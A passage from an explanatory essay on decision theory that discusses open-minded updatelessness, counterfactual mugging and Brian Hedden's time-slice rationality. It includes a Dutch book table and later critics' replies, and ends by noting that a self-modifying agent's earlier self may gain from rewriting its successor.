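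Other drivers can sometimes exploit an open-minded Alice. In the 50% row, a normal predictor can go straight because it knows this will make Alice think of crazy drivers and swerve. Alice then gets −1 from a driver who would have swerved for a closed-minded Alice. A variant of Alice avoids this by refusing to revise her policy when doing so would let others exploit her, but she also crashes into every driver who really is crazy. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, who describe this variant, therefore prefer the Alice who can sometimes be exploited.

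Under the proposal, the early stage binds later stages only on the possibilities it had considered, and a later stage decides what it should have thought about the rest. This could help with a weakness of policy selection. If an agent has committed to paying Omega and then thinks for the first time of an Omega that asks only about even digits, it could revise its prior to include such an Omega and might stop paying. Working out that the digit is even would not release the agent from its commitment, because it had always known that this was possible.

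In mathematics, however, new possibilities are hard to distinguish from new facts. A reasoner that has never heard of a theorem may be able to state it as soon as someone asks. Macé, Clifton and Kollin leave logical uncertainty to later work. They also don't settle when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded. It might do so if others could predict a fixed policy more easily.

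### Do past and present selves owe each other anything?

All these positions assume that disagreement between an agent's stages is at least a defect. The philosopher Brian Hedden denies this in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015). He argues that what a person ought to believe at one time never depends directly on what they believe at another. He also holds that beliefs about one's own past and future opinions should play the same role as beliefs about other people's opinions.

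One of Hedden's arguments uses a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and makes one exact copy in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. Yet if the copy in Los Angeles gets new evidence, we can say what she ought to believe without settling who she is, because only her current evidence matters. A rule that ties her beliefs to those of her earlier self would make the answer depend on a theory of personal identity. Hedden also argues that being rational means responding sensibly to one's perspective, and that this perspective consists of one's present state of mind.

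The usual reply is that a person whose beliefs shift without good reason can lose money for certain. In Hedden's example, someone gives E a probability of 0.5 and gives H a probability of 0.75 if E is true, but will in fact give H only 0.65 after learning E. A bookie can offer these bets, each of which looks fair at the time:

| Bet | E and H | E but not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet, before learning about E | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
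| Second bet, before learning about E | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Third bet, offered only after learning E | −$35 | +$65 | Not offered |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

If each offer is sweetened by a cent or two, the person accepts every bet and loses about $5 whatever happens. Hedden sees this as a Prisoner's Dilemma between two selves. Each does what is best by its own beliefs, and both end up worse off than if they had declined. We don't call two prisoners irrational for defecting just because they could have done better together, so he thinks we shouldn't call the two selves irrational either.

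On Hedden's view, neither the self before the toss nor the self after it has to defer to the other in counterfactual mugging, and a decision theory that lets them disagree violates no requirement of rationality. He thinks stability over time will usually come about anyway, because each body of evidence supports exactly one state of belief, so a person who always believes what their evidence supports will change their mind only when the evidence changes. For a reasoner that is still computing, this would require a uniquely correct prior over mathematics, which nobody has found. Such a prior also wouldn't end the disagreement over paying, which arises even between selves with perfect beliefs.

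Critics have looked for norms that Hedden's arguments do not rule out. Abelard Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016), defends norms that govern processes, such as a stretch of reasoning, rather than states of mind at two separate times. Hedden has answered that these norms may exist but matter only because good reasoning tends to lead to better beliefs. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one norm across time, that of filling in the details of one's incomplete plans. Both proposals matter for limited reasoners, whose thinking takes time and who rarely plan everything at once.

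Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025), argues that a person whose evidence gets worse should keep the beliefs that their better evidence supported. Dropping them would foreseeably make the person less accurate and open to simple Dutch books. A reasoner that has proved a lemma and then discarded the working seems to be in a similar position. If the discarded proof was its only support for the lemma, it does better to trust the earlier stage than to start again. But this is a reason to respect what an earlier stage knew, whereas following the earlier stage in a mugging means acting as if the agent didn't know something it now knows.

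If Hedden is right, the charge that the later self is irrational fails, but an early self that can rewrite its successor will still gain by its own standards from doing so. Someone building an agent that can change its own code would have to deal with that incentive whether or not the agent's earlier and later selves owe each other anything.
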